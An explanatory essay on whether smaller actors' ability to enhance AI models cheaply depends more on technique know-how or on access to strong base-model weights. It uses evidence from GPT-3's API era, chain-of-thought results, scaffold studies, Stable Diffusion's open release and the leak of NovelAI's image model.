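# Do cheap AI enhancements depend on access to strong model weights?

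## Base models, enhancements and the question of what limits smaller actors

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the weights and is extremely expensive for a leading model. Once the model exists, people can make it more capable or cheaper to run for a small fraction of that cost. They can word their requests better, connect the model to a search engine, train it a little further on their own documents, or compress it to fit on a single machine. A university laboratory or a small company can afford all of this if it has a strong model to work on. Researchers and policy analysts disagree about whether the know-how or the model is scarcer, and the answer affects whether anyone can control how far AI capabilities spread.

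### Weights and pretraining

A model consists of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each weight is the strength of one connection between units. In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text cut into tokens (word fragments, about four to every three words). The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of predictions, the weights encode grammar, facts and a good deal of programming and mathematics. Image models are trained in a comparable way on very large collections of pictures. Anyone with the weights file and the necessary hardware can run, copy and alter the model.

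This stage produces a raw base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly. Developers then post-train it into something like a usable assistant. "Base model" without "raw" refers more broadly to whatever model an enhancement starts from, which its developer has often already post-trained.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the evidence on AI, pretraining a frontier model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

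Later training takes less computation than pretraining mainly because it uses less data. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the total computation is about 6 × weights × tokens. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, apply this rule to Orca, a model with 13 billion weights. Orca was pretrained on a trillion tokens. Its later training used six million examples of about a thousand tokens each, repeated four times, for a total of 24 billion tokens. Because the number of weights is the same in both stages, the later training took about 2.5% as much computation as pretraining. Most of the techniques they reviewed took less, typically under 1%.

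Few developers publish a full breakdown by stage, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 32 billion weights on a cluster of 1,024 high-end chips. Pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about 9. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run cost $2.75 million. Post-training took a larger share of the time than the token counts would suggest. Pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens, while *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion, under 1% as much. The extra time went on running each post-training stage repeatedly to find settings that worked, evaluating intermediate versions, and dealing with cluster faults. The team later ran one post-training stage for another 21 days on 224 chips, which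 adds about $226,000 at the same price.

A cheaper project had a higher ratio of pretraining to post-training compute. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 chip-hours of pretraining and 4,000 of post-training, within a total budget of roughly €500,000.

### Ways of improving a finished model

An enhancement is any change after pretraining that makes a model more capable or cheaper to use. Several kinds leave the weights unchanged. Prompting means changing the model's input, such as by adding a few solved examples or asking it to reason step by step. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in repeated steps. For example, it might break a programming task into parts, run the code the model writes and return any errors to it. Sampling many answers means asking the model the same question many times and choosing one. The user can take the most common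 answer or have a second model grade the candidates. These methods need little or no training, but some make each use more expensive, since a hundred answers cost about a hundred times as much to produce as one.

Other enhancements change the weights. Fine-tuning continues training on a small, chosen dataset, such as a hospital's radiology images. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check the result. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Because it needs a better model to copy from, it is a cheap way to catch up with leading models but a poor way to overtake them. Quantization adds no ability but makes a model cheaper to run by storing each weight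 in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. A model with 32 billion weights fills 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 16 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Davidson and colleagues compare these different enhancements using a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The gain is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the estimated training computation it would have needed to match its enhanced score without the enhancement. A gain of 5 on a mathematics test means that the enhancement raised the score as much as using five times the training computation would have. The enhanced model may still be worse at other tasks than a model trained with five times the computation, because extra pretraining tends to help with nearly everything, while an enhancement often helps with one kind of task.

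### Low-rank adaptation

Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. The formula for this method shows how much the base model contributes.

A model stores its weights in rectangular grids, or matrices. Call one of them W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces W with

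W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small. Multiplying B by A gives a grid of the same size as W, so the two add together entry by entry. Only the numbers in B and A change during training. B starts as all zeros, which means that the product is zero as well and the model begins by behaving exactly as it did before.

Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096, a typical size. It holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or one for every 256. With so few numbers, B and A can only produce changes of a fairly simple form. Hu and colleagues found that such changes were enough to match or beat full fine-tuning on the models they tried. *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant, still starts from the same formula.

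For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, LoRA reduced the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Running the model still requires the 350-gigabyte original, because a LoRA file contains only corrections to those particular weights.

### Finding the binding constraint

"What limits smaller actors" can mean several things, and economists have a stricter version of the question. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) wrote about governments of poor countries that receive long lists of recommended reforms but have the political strength for only a few. They advised targeting the most binding constraint, the one whose relaxation would have the largest direct effect on growth. This may not be the obstacle that looks biggest. For example, lifting a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing will do almost nothing for growth if the country lacks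 worthwhile investments.

In AI, the binding constraint is the input that would most raise what an actor can achieve if it increased while the others stayed fixed. The actors considered here are mid-resourced companies, universities and state programmes, with roughly one million to a few hundred million dollars for AI development. Their inputs are a base model, knowledge of enhancement techniques, computing hardware, data and skilled people.

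Two tests help to separate the first two inputs. One is to hold the technique fixed and change the base model. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a team that did this almost by accident while fine-tuning software to recognise British wildlife in photographs from automatic cameras. The team kept its data and training recipe but switched to a newer base model that others had trained and released. In like-for-like comparisons on the team's main evaluation set, the switch improved results more than anything else the study varied, including the team's own data.

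The other test is to hold the base model fixed and change the technique. A newsletter essay, Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, gives an example from OLMoE, a small language model. Between two versions of its instruction-following variant, better post-training raised the average score on a set of evaluations from 35 to 48, with most of the pretraining untouched. ("Most" means that the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

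Both inputs can matter a lot, and two anecdotes about different kinds of model don't show which matters more. The tests become informative when someone runs both on the same tasks, with changes a real actor could make. Even then, the inputs interact. Step-by-step prompting, for example, usually helps larger models more than smaller ones, so its measured value depends on which model the experimenter holds fixed. Hausmann and colleagues faced the same difficulty with economic reforms, which can help or hurt depending on what else is wrong in the economy, and settled for looking at large direct effects.

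How much an input contributes is also a separate question from how scarce it is. A base model may supply nearly all of a system's ability and still not be what its user lacks, if anyone can download an equally good one. For an actor who already has the best open-weight model (a model whose weights anyone may download), a better base model means one whose weights a company keeps private. The lag between open-weight and closed models can be fairly short. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trailed the top closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months.

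### Two positions

On one view, capability spreads as know-how spreads. Davidson and colleagues argue that only a few organisations can push the frontier forward by pretraining, but a much wider range of actors can do so by enhancement, possibly in ways the original developer did not foresee. If so, regulators who watch only the largest training runs would miss some advances in capability. Techniques are also hard to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for RAND, that some of the field's most valuable ideas are compact enough to leak in a casual conversation.

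Know-how also makes pretraining cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an "access effect", in which better chips and algorithms lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more actors can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. If that trend continues, guarding today's weights will do little more than delay smaller actors from reaching the same performance.

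The opposing view is that know-how is worth little without a strong model, so whoever releases or guards the weights decides who gets the capability. RAND (2024) made this case in an earlier study of how to protect weights from theft. A weight file is the product of expensive computation, data and algorithmic improvements, and anyone who wants to reproduce it needs all three. A thief who has the file needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough hardware to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model of that period at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

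The Interconnects essay gives a technical reason to think that the base model comes first. It treats post-training as elicitation, meaning that it draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. The essay compares this to a Formula 1 team that starts the season with a new chassis and engine and spends the year refining the aerodynamics. Lap times may improve enormously, but the chassis and engine stay the same. The essay accepts that post-training can also teach a model new skills, but argues that drawing out existing abilities is far more efficient, at least for now. If teaching new skills became efficient too, a weak base model would be less of a handicap.

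The two camps disagree less than they seem to. When Davidson and colleagues say that many actors could enhance frontier models, they assume that those actors can get access to the models somehow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise warn that small teams could use cheap techniques to amplify base models that are already public. The camps disagree about whether strong base models will stay available to people who can't make them, and whether anyone can prevent that. Pilz and colleagues give some support to each side. Alongside the access effect they describe a "performance effect", by which the same improvements let the biggest spenders train better models too and so stay ahead. They also note that those leaders can remove the cost barrier for everyone else by publishing their weights. A developer can't undo the publication of one model but need not publish the next, and according to *Can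 Open Be Too Open?* (2026), users who can't train a model themselves still depend on the developer for newer ones.

Other inputs can also limit smaller actors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. Pilz and colleagues add that a large stock of chips doesn't guarantee a powerful model either, because large training runs are difficult to engineer. Hardware can be an obstacle even for an actor who has the weights and knows how to use them. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models. A small hospital could download the weights and still lack the hardware to run them.

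## 2020 to 2022: which enhancements work through an API and which need the weights

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, then by far the largest language model of its kind, but did not release the weights. Customers used an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to call another) to send text to OpenAI's servers and receive text back. This is called black-box access, because users choose the inputs and see the outputs while the provider keeps the model. For the next two years, most people who wanted to improve a strong language model had to work without its weights or use a weaker model that they could download.

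### GPT-3 and the models people could download

Users without access to GPT-3's weights could still improve its performance by putting examples of a task in the prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave the model 10 to 100 solved examples followed by a new case, and it continued the pattern. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, adding examples raised accuracy from 64.3% to 71.2%. They also trained smaller versions, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, and found that larger models often benefited more from examples.

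OpenAI said that sales would help pay for its work and also gave a safety reason. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, it promised to cut off customers who used the model for spam or harassment. It wrote that access "cannot be adjusted" after an open release.

Others set out to build a GPT-3 that people could download. EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, first built GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion weights, and then GPT-J, with 6 billion (InfoQ, 2021). It followed these in February 2022 with GPT-NeoX-20B, which was about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Its developers believed it was the largest model of its type with public weights (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022, *GPT-NeoX-20B*). In May, Meta announced OPT, offering versions with up to 66 billion weights to everyone but the 175-billion version only to researchers who applied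 for it (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). BLOOM, with 176 billion weights, was the first of these models that was both as large as GPT-3 and publicly downloadable. Hundreds of researchers built it on a French public supercomputer (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*).

Open models took two years to match GPT-3's size, and by then OpenAI was selling better models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) compared 30 models on the same tests with the same style of prompt. The ten open models trailed the others on every core task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, two OpenAI models scored 52.1% and 35.0%, and no other model scored above 16%.

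Size explains only part of the open models' lag. The most accurate model overall was an OpenAI model trained further to follow instructions. An Anthropic model with similar training came third with 52 billion weights, just behind a model ten times its size. So OPT and BLOOM also lacked good post-training. People who downloaded them could attempt it themselves because they had the weights, and Le Scao and colleagues improved BLOOM by fine-tuning it on many tasks at once.

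### Chain-of-thought prompting and model size

Early in 2022 Google researchers published another technique that was free to copy. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared two prompts containing the same solved examples, usually eight. The standard prompt included only the answer to each question, while the chain-of-thought prompt added a few sentences of working before the answer. In one example, a man with five tennis balls buys two cans of three balls each. The standard prompt gives the answer as 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first shows that the cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

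The team tried both prompts on five model families and several kinds of reasoning task. These are some of the results on GSM8K:

| Model | Weights | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| UL2 (Google) | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3, later version | about 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
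| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Wei and colleagues concluded that the gains appear at around 100 billion weights, but their own figures fit that threshold only loosely. PaLM's score tripled at 62 billion, while LaMDA's rose much less at 137 billion, so training mattered as well as size. Below 10 billion weights, the technique usually lowered scores. Small models wrote fluent but nonsensical reasoning, got simple arithmetic wrong or never reached an answer.

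Two further trials with LaMDA help explain why. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning steps, which gave it extra computation but no intermediate results. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither beat the standard prompt. The gain seems to come from writing down a correct step and then building on it, so a model that gets the steps wrong doesn't benefit.

In early 2022, an OpenAI customer could triple a score by adding eight examples to the prompt, but someone with a downloaded model got little from this technique. Wei and colleagues did not test the downloadable GPT-NeoX-20B, but UL2, which is the same size, gained 0.3 points.

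One cheap enhancement, however, helped a smaller model more. The same team passed the equations in each model's working to an ordinary calculator program. On MAWPS, a set of easier problems, this raised UL2's score from 19.1% to 42.7% by making up for its weak arithmetic, while the largest PaLM's score, already 93.3%, barely changed. On the harder GSM8K problems, the calculator added only two or three points to either model, since correct arithmetic is little use when the reasoning is wrong.

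These findings no longer describe small models. Wei and colleagues left the problem of getting small models to reason to later research, and developers have since solved much of it through training. They fine-tune the models on worked solutions, often written by a larger model, or use reinforcement learning. Models with a few billion weights now write out sensible reasoning steps without special prompting and score well above PaLM's 57% on problems of this kind. But that training changes the weights, so an enhancement that began as a prompt anyone could type now depends on someone with access to the weights having trained the model first.

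### What each kind of access allows

Whether an enhancement works through an API depends on which part of the system it changes. The table sorts the main enhancements by the minimum access each one needs.

| Enhancement | Access needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Black-box | Only the input text changes. |
| Retrieval (finding relevant documents and adding them to the prompt) | Black-box | The search runs on the user's side, and the results go in as text. |
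| Tools, such as a calculator or web search | Black-box | The user's program reads the output, runs the tool and sends back the result. |
| Scaffolds | Black-box | The loop, the memory and the instructions all sit outside the model. |
| Sampling many answers, with a vote or a checker | Black-box | It takes only repeated outputs. |
| Ranking answers by the model's own confidence | Partial: token probabilities | The provider has to return the probability of each token along with the text. |
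| Fine-tuning within a provider's limits | Partial: hosted fine-tuning | The provider trains the model on the user's data and keeps the result. |
| Unrestricted LoRA or full fine-tuning | Full weights | Training has to trace errors back through the model's internal calculations, by whatever method the user chooses. |
| Continued pretraining on large amounts of new text | Full weights | It may change every weight, over a long run that the user controls. |
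| Merging (combining the weights of several models) | Full weights of each model | It is arithmetic on the files themselves. |
| Quantization | Full weights | It rewrites the weights file itself. |
| Editing activations (the numbers passing between layers as the model runs) | Full weights | An API returns only the end of the calculation. |
| Offline use | Full weights | The whole model has to run on the user's machines. |

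Some of these boundaries are commercial. A provider could compress a model or edit its activations for a customer, who would then need the provider's permission instead of the weights.

Partial access varies widely. Liang and colleagues treated text plus token probabilities as the normal form of API access for researchers in 2022. Hosted fine-tuning offers more than this, but less than holding the weights. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service while trying to improve agents built on GPT-4. The service accepted only supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and probably adjusted only a small set of added weights. METR thought full access might have produced substantially stronger results.

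### What a black-box user can lose

First, black-box users do not control the price. Black and colleagues tested their own model both with and without solved examples, but could afford to test GPT-3 only without them. Running a model from its weights also costs money, however. Liang and colleagues spent $38,001 on commercial APIs and used about 19,500 chip-hours on the open models, which would cost about $39,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

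A provider can also change the model behind the API, or leave customers unsure which model they are using. Zhang and colleagues failed to reproduce one of GPT-3's published scores through OpenAI's service. When GPT-3 also did badly at recognising hate speech, they suspected that the service included safety controls that the 2020 model had lacked. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) still could not pin the exact version of one of five commercial models, a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

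Enhancements that work through an API also require the provider's permission, as OpenAI made clear in its 2020 statement. The provider decides which uses count as harmful, and a customer who loses access loses every enhancement that depended on it. Customers who follow the rules can also lose access, because a provider may retire a model or withdraw a service, as OpenAI has since moved to do with hosted fine-tuning. Downloaded weights keep working as long as their owner has machines to run them.

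The need for such machines is the main argument for the API. At 16 bits per weight, BLOOM takes up 352 gigabytes, so just holding it in memory requires five 80-gigabyte chips. An API customer in 2022 needed no such hardware and got a better model. Renting was usually the better choice for a university that wanted to prompt a model or build software around it, but a poor choice for one that wanted to retrain the model or be certain of having the same one the next year.

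### The same scaffold on different models

An API customer who loses access to a model can use the same scaffold with another one. How much of the gain they keep depends on how much of it came from the scaffold alone.

Starace tested this with three scaffolds and five models. The simplest scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Another had it write a full plan, then carry it out in a fresh session. In the most elaborate one, the model took turns as planner, worker and reviewer. Starace ran each combination of scaffold and model three times on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as web research and reading files.

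On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini and 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Among the Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most from the structured designs on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

The 28-point gap probably overstates the effect of scaffold design. It excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold, which did worst with Opus on these questions, also used a different web tool from the other two. The study also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, which may have made a planning scaffold more helpful. The differences between models are harder to attribute to the test setup, since all five ran under the same conditions.

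A larger experiment found that scaffolds hardly mattered. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific fields, for a total of more than 25,000 runs. The models' reasoning ability, which the team estimated from separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold accounted for 1.5%. In the abstract, the team attributes the 41.4% to the base model. These shares depend on which models and scaffolds the team compared. The models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, while both scaffolds were fairly simple loops. A wider range of scaffolds would probably have accounted for a larger share.

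In a more telling test from the same study, the team pasted steps from earlier successful runs into a model's history before it began, which is about as much help as any scaffold could give. On routine work such as setting up a simulation, one or two good steps raised the success rate. On harder reasoning problems such as identifying an unknown molecule from its spectra, scores improved only when the pasted steps had nearly solved the problem, so the scaffold could not supply the reasoning the model lacked.

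Scaffolds can still change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. On a web-browsing test it was only 0.15, though that estimate is very uncertain. Even where rankings are stable, a scaffold can change how a model works. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 read answers off an image of a chart in 3% of CORE-Bench cases in Anthropic's own scaffold, and in 31% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent scored lower, largely because such fallback methods often failed.

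Developers can reduce this dependence through training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its own model, reports that the model's abilities carried over well between scaffolds with different instructions and tools. DeepSeek links this to training data that covered many tool formats and environments. To make another model robust in the same way, an outside user would have to train it, which requires at least hosted fine-tuning.

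## 2022: Stable Diffusion's open release and the leak of NovelAI's image model

Until August 2022, people could either rent a strong image generator or download a weaker one, the same choice that users of language models had. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and its rival Midjourney turned written descriptions into convincing pictures, but both companies kept their weights private. On 22 August, Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of a competing model, Stable Diffusion. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing."

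Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the project, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, and Stability supplied the chips. The developers' documentation, CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, lists 150,000 chip-hours on 256 of Nvidia's A100s, or about 24 days. Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder, valued this at $600,000, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*, although Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, cites him for a figure of about $300,000. The $600,000 covers only chip time, and The Decoder thought that research staff and data probably cost more. Mostaque guessed that training DALL-E 2, which was still the better model at the time, had taken about a million chip-hours.

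### How the model fits on a home graphics card

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that a program has added to a picture. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and takes perhaps 50 steps. At each step, the model predicts the noise, guided by the user's text, and the program removes a little of it.

Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which was slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, noted that training the strongest ones could take 150 to 1,000 days of work for a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. Their own method compresses the pictures first. A separate network, the autoencoder, learns to shrink a picture to a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and to expand it again with little visible loss. In Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour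 values each (786,432 numbers) becomes a grid of 64 × 64 × 4 (16,384 numbers). The diffusion network therefore handles 48 times fewer numbers at every step. Its training reduces the average value of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where z_t is the latent with noise added, t is the step, which sets how much noise there is, c is the encoded text, ε is the true noise and ε_θ is the network's prediction. The expansion back to pixels happens only once, at the end.

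The model was also small. Its diffusion network had 860 million weights and its text encoder had 123 million, according to the developers' notes copied on GitLink. Together, they were almost 180 times smaller than GPT-3. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, and many gaming cards had that much. So, unlike people working with open language models such as BLOOM, the image community had a model close to the best commercial ones and could run it on hardware they already owned.

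### Teaching the model a new subject

Stable Diffusion could draw a dog but not a particular user's dog. Researchers published two solutions in the month of its release.

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced textual inversion, which gives the model a new word, written S*. A text encoder represents each word as a list of numbers. Textual inversion keeps every weight fixed and searches for a list for S* that makes the prompt "a photo of S*" reproduce three to five pictures of the subject. The user can then ask for "an oil painting of S*". The search took 5,000 steps on two V100 chips. It changes no weights but has to trace errors back through them, so it needs the same access as fine-tuning. The team used an earlier public model from Rombach's group.

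*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, developed at Google, that changes the model's weights. The method fine-tunes the model on three to five photographs labelled "a [V] dog", with [V] standing for a rare string of letters. Training on these alone can make the model lose the ability to generate other dogs, so the method also trains it on about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs that the model generated beforehand. The whole process takes about five minutes on one A100.

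The same team's results give a rare chance to change the technique and the base model separately. They measured how closely generated pictures resembled the subject, on a scale where real photographs of the subject scored 0.774:

| Technique | Base model | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | Stable Diffusion | 0.569 |
| DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion | 0.668 |
| DreamBooth | Imagen (Google, private) | 0.696 |

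Switching technique added 0.099, more than the 0.028 added by switching to the stronger base model. But both models could already generate images of dogs, backpacks and teapots, and DreamBooth relies heavily on that ability. In a separate test with five subjects on Imagen, the score fell from 0.744 to 0.303 when Ruiz and colleagues left the category word, such as "dog", out of the training labels, because the method then had to build the subject almost from nothing.

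A DreamBooth model is a complete new copy of the base model, several gigabytes in size. The independent researcher Simo Ryu avoided making a full copy by applying LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. According to Replicate's *Introducing LoRA*, this cut training from about twenty minutes to as little as eight and produced files of around 5 megabytes. Hobbyists could then keep hundreds of styles and characters on an ordinary disk.

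### ControlNet

Words are a clumsy way to specify a pose or the layout of a room. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, let users supply an outline, a stick figure or a depth map as well. Their method, ControlNet, locks the original model and makes a trainable copy of the half that analyses the noisy picture. If F(x; Θ) is the output of one locked block with weights Θ, the block with control gives

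y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ′))

where c is the outline or pose, Θ′ are the copy's weights, and Z₁ and Z₂ are small connecting layers. Both layers start with all their weights at zero, so, as with LoRA, the model at first behaves exactly as before. As training proceeds, the connections grow and the copy begins to steer the original.

The Stanford team trained a depth-map version on 200,000 images in five days, using a single gaming card. Stability had trained its own depth-guided model on over 12 million images, using thousands of hours on a cluster of A100s. Twelve people studied 100 pictures from each model, then did about as well as chance at identifying which model had made each of 200 new pictures. Both models started from Stable Diffusion 2, so the better technique avoided most of the later training but still relied on the pretraining.

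Much of ControlNet's ability to interpret sketches came from the copied weights. When the team replaced each copied block with a single small layer, the system could no longer interpret a sketch unless the prompt also described it well. ControlNet also worked on hobbyists' fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion without further training, because those versions had the same structure.

### Where the techniques came from

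| Technique | Origin | Date | Reported training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Microsoft | 2021 | Designed for language models |
| Textual inversion | Tel Aviv University and NVIDIA | August 2022 | 5,000 steps on two V100s |
| DreamBooth | Google and Boston University | August 2022 | 5 minutes on one A100 |
| DreamBooth for Stable Diffusion | XavierXiao, a developer on GitHub | September 2022 | 15 minutes on two A6000s |
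| LoRA for Stable Diffusion | Simo Ryu | By early 2023 | 8 minutes or more |
| ControlNet | Stanford University | February 2023 | 5 days on one RTX 3090 Ti (depth maps) |

Companies and universities invented the main methods, and outsiders adapted them and made them easy to use. Synced's *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine Tuning* (2023) credits independent researchers such as Ryu with the idea of using LoRA on images. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, then added it to its own software. Volunteers wrote interfaces such as AUTOMATIC1111's web page, which let people use most of these tools through buttons and sliders. Users shared thousands of fine-tuned models and add-ons on the site Civitai.

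DreamBooth is the clearest evidence on whether know-how was scarce. Google published the method but did not release Imagen, so outsiders could read exactly how to personalise a model they could not get. XavierXiao set up a version for Stable Diffusion on 6 September, fifteen days after that model's public release. According to the project's notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Dreambooth-Stable-Diffusion*, it used Stable Diffusion because neither Imagen nor its weights were available. The code was a lightly edited version of the textual inversion team's.

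The adaptation took some skill. XavierXiao found that the published learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, made the results hard to edit, and cut it to a tenth. The first version used eight pictures of the general category to keep the model from forgetting it, and three days later the recommended number in the notes was 100 or 200. But one capable programmer did the work in days and then released the result for free.

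The release is imperfect evidence of the effect of strong weights, because Stable Diffusion was also free, ran on cheap hardware and came with permission to modify it. The textual inversion research used an earlier open image model from Rombach's group, but that model attracted a much smaller following. The earlier model's pictures were worse, which suggests that quality mattered, though Stability also did far more to publicise its model.

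### The NovelAI leak

NovelAI, an American company that sold a story-writing service, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a large collection of tagged anime illustrations. It began selling access to the resulting model on 3 October 2022. On 6 October someone broke into the company's GitHub account and secondary repositories, and its source code and image-model weights were soon available for public download. NovelAI confirmed the breach and said the leaked material included proprietary software and source code.

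That month the company also explained much of its technique in a blog post, *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion*, which described changes to the model's structure and training. One change was to take the text encoding from the encoder's second-to-last layer instead of its last. NovelAI, a small company, got this idea from Google's paper on Imagen, a closed model.

Outsiders now had the code, a description of the method and the finished weights, but they mostly used the weights. Hobbyists already knew roughly how to fine-tune an anime model, because they had made one called Waifu Diffusion. With the leaked weights, they didn't have to repeat NovelAI's long training run or its work on the data.

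They spread the leaked model mainly by merging, which combines the weights of two models one by one:

merged weight = (1 − α) × A + α × B

With α at 0.5, weights of 0.20 in model A and 0.30 in model B merge into 0.25. A variant, A + (B − C), subtracts the original Stable Diffusion (C) from a fine-tuned model (B) to isolate what the fine-tuning changed, then adds that change to a third model (A). Merging works here because all the models descend from the same base, so their weights still have similar roles. It requires no training and takes minutes on a home computer.

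Users commonly say that most anime models of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 generation contain some of NovelAI's weights. Because these models have been merged repeatedly, this is hard to prove for any one of them, and the company has no single file to pursue. In May 2023 a user called stopleakedmodel posted a complaint in Japanese on the page of one merge, endlessMix. The user warned in the title that uploaders were responsible for pirated copies, and that people who posted pictures made with them might be too.

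### Sexual images and copied styles

Stability included a filter for unwanted images, but users could adjust or disable it. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stability's own website blocked many sexual and violent prompts. The licence made users responsible for acting legally and ethically, and the developers listed sexual content made without consent as a misuse, but neither measure could stop someone from running the model at home.

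Abuse of Stable Diffusion began before its official release. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that the weights reportedly leaked on the message board 4chan in mid-August, and that users there made pornographic fakes of celebrities. Reddit later used its rules on non-consensual intimate images to ban several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography. DreamBooth and LoRA made it easier to target private individuals, because a method that can learn a pet's appearance from five photographs can also learn a person's.

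Artists objected to a different use. According to Nieman Lab, a user called 5you collected illustrations by the Korean artist Kim Jung Gi from Google Images, without permission, and used them to make Stable Diffusion imitate his style. Both kinds of harm required the open weights, a handful of pictures and a published method.

### Which later models people adopted

Users moved to a better open model only when it suited what they wanted to do. If the weights were what mattered, they should have moved to each better model as it appeared.

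Stability released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, but many people stayed with version 1.5. Willison wrote at the time that a new text encoder had broken many familiar prompts, such as those that added the name of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski to improve a picture. Stability had also filtered sexual images out of the training data. This annoyed some users, who also complained that it made the model worse at drawing people. An added word or a LoRA file works properly only with the model family it was trained for, so every new add-on for version 1.5 gave users another reason to stay with it.

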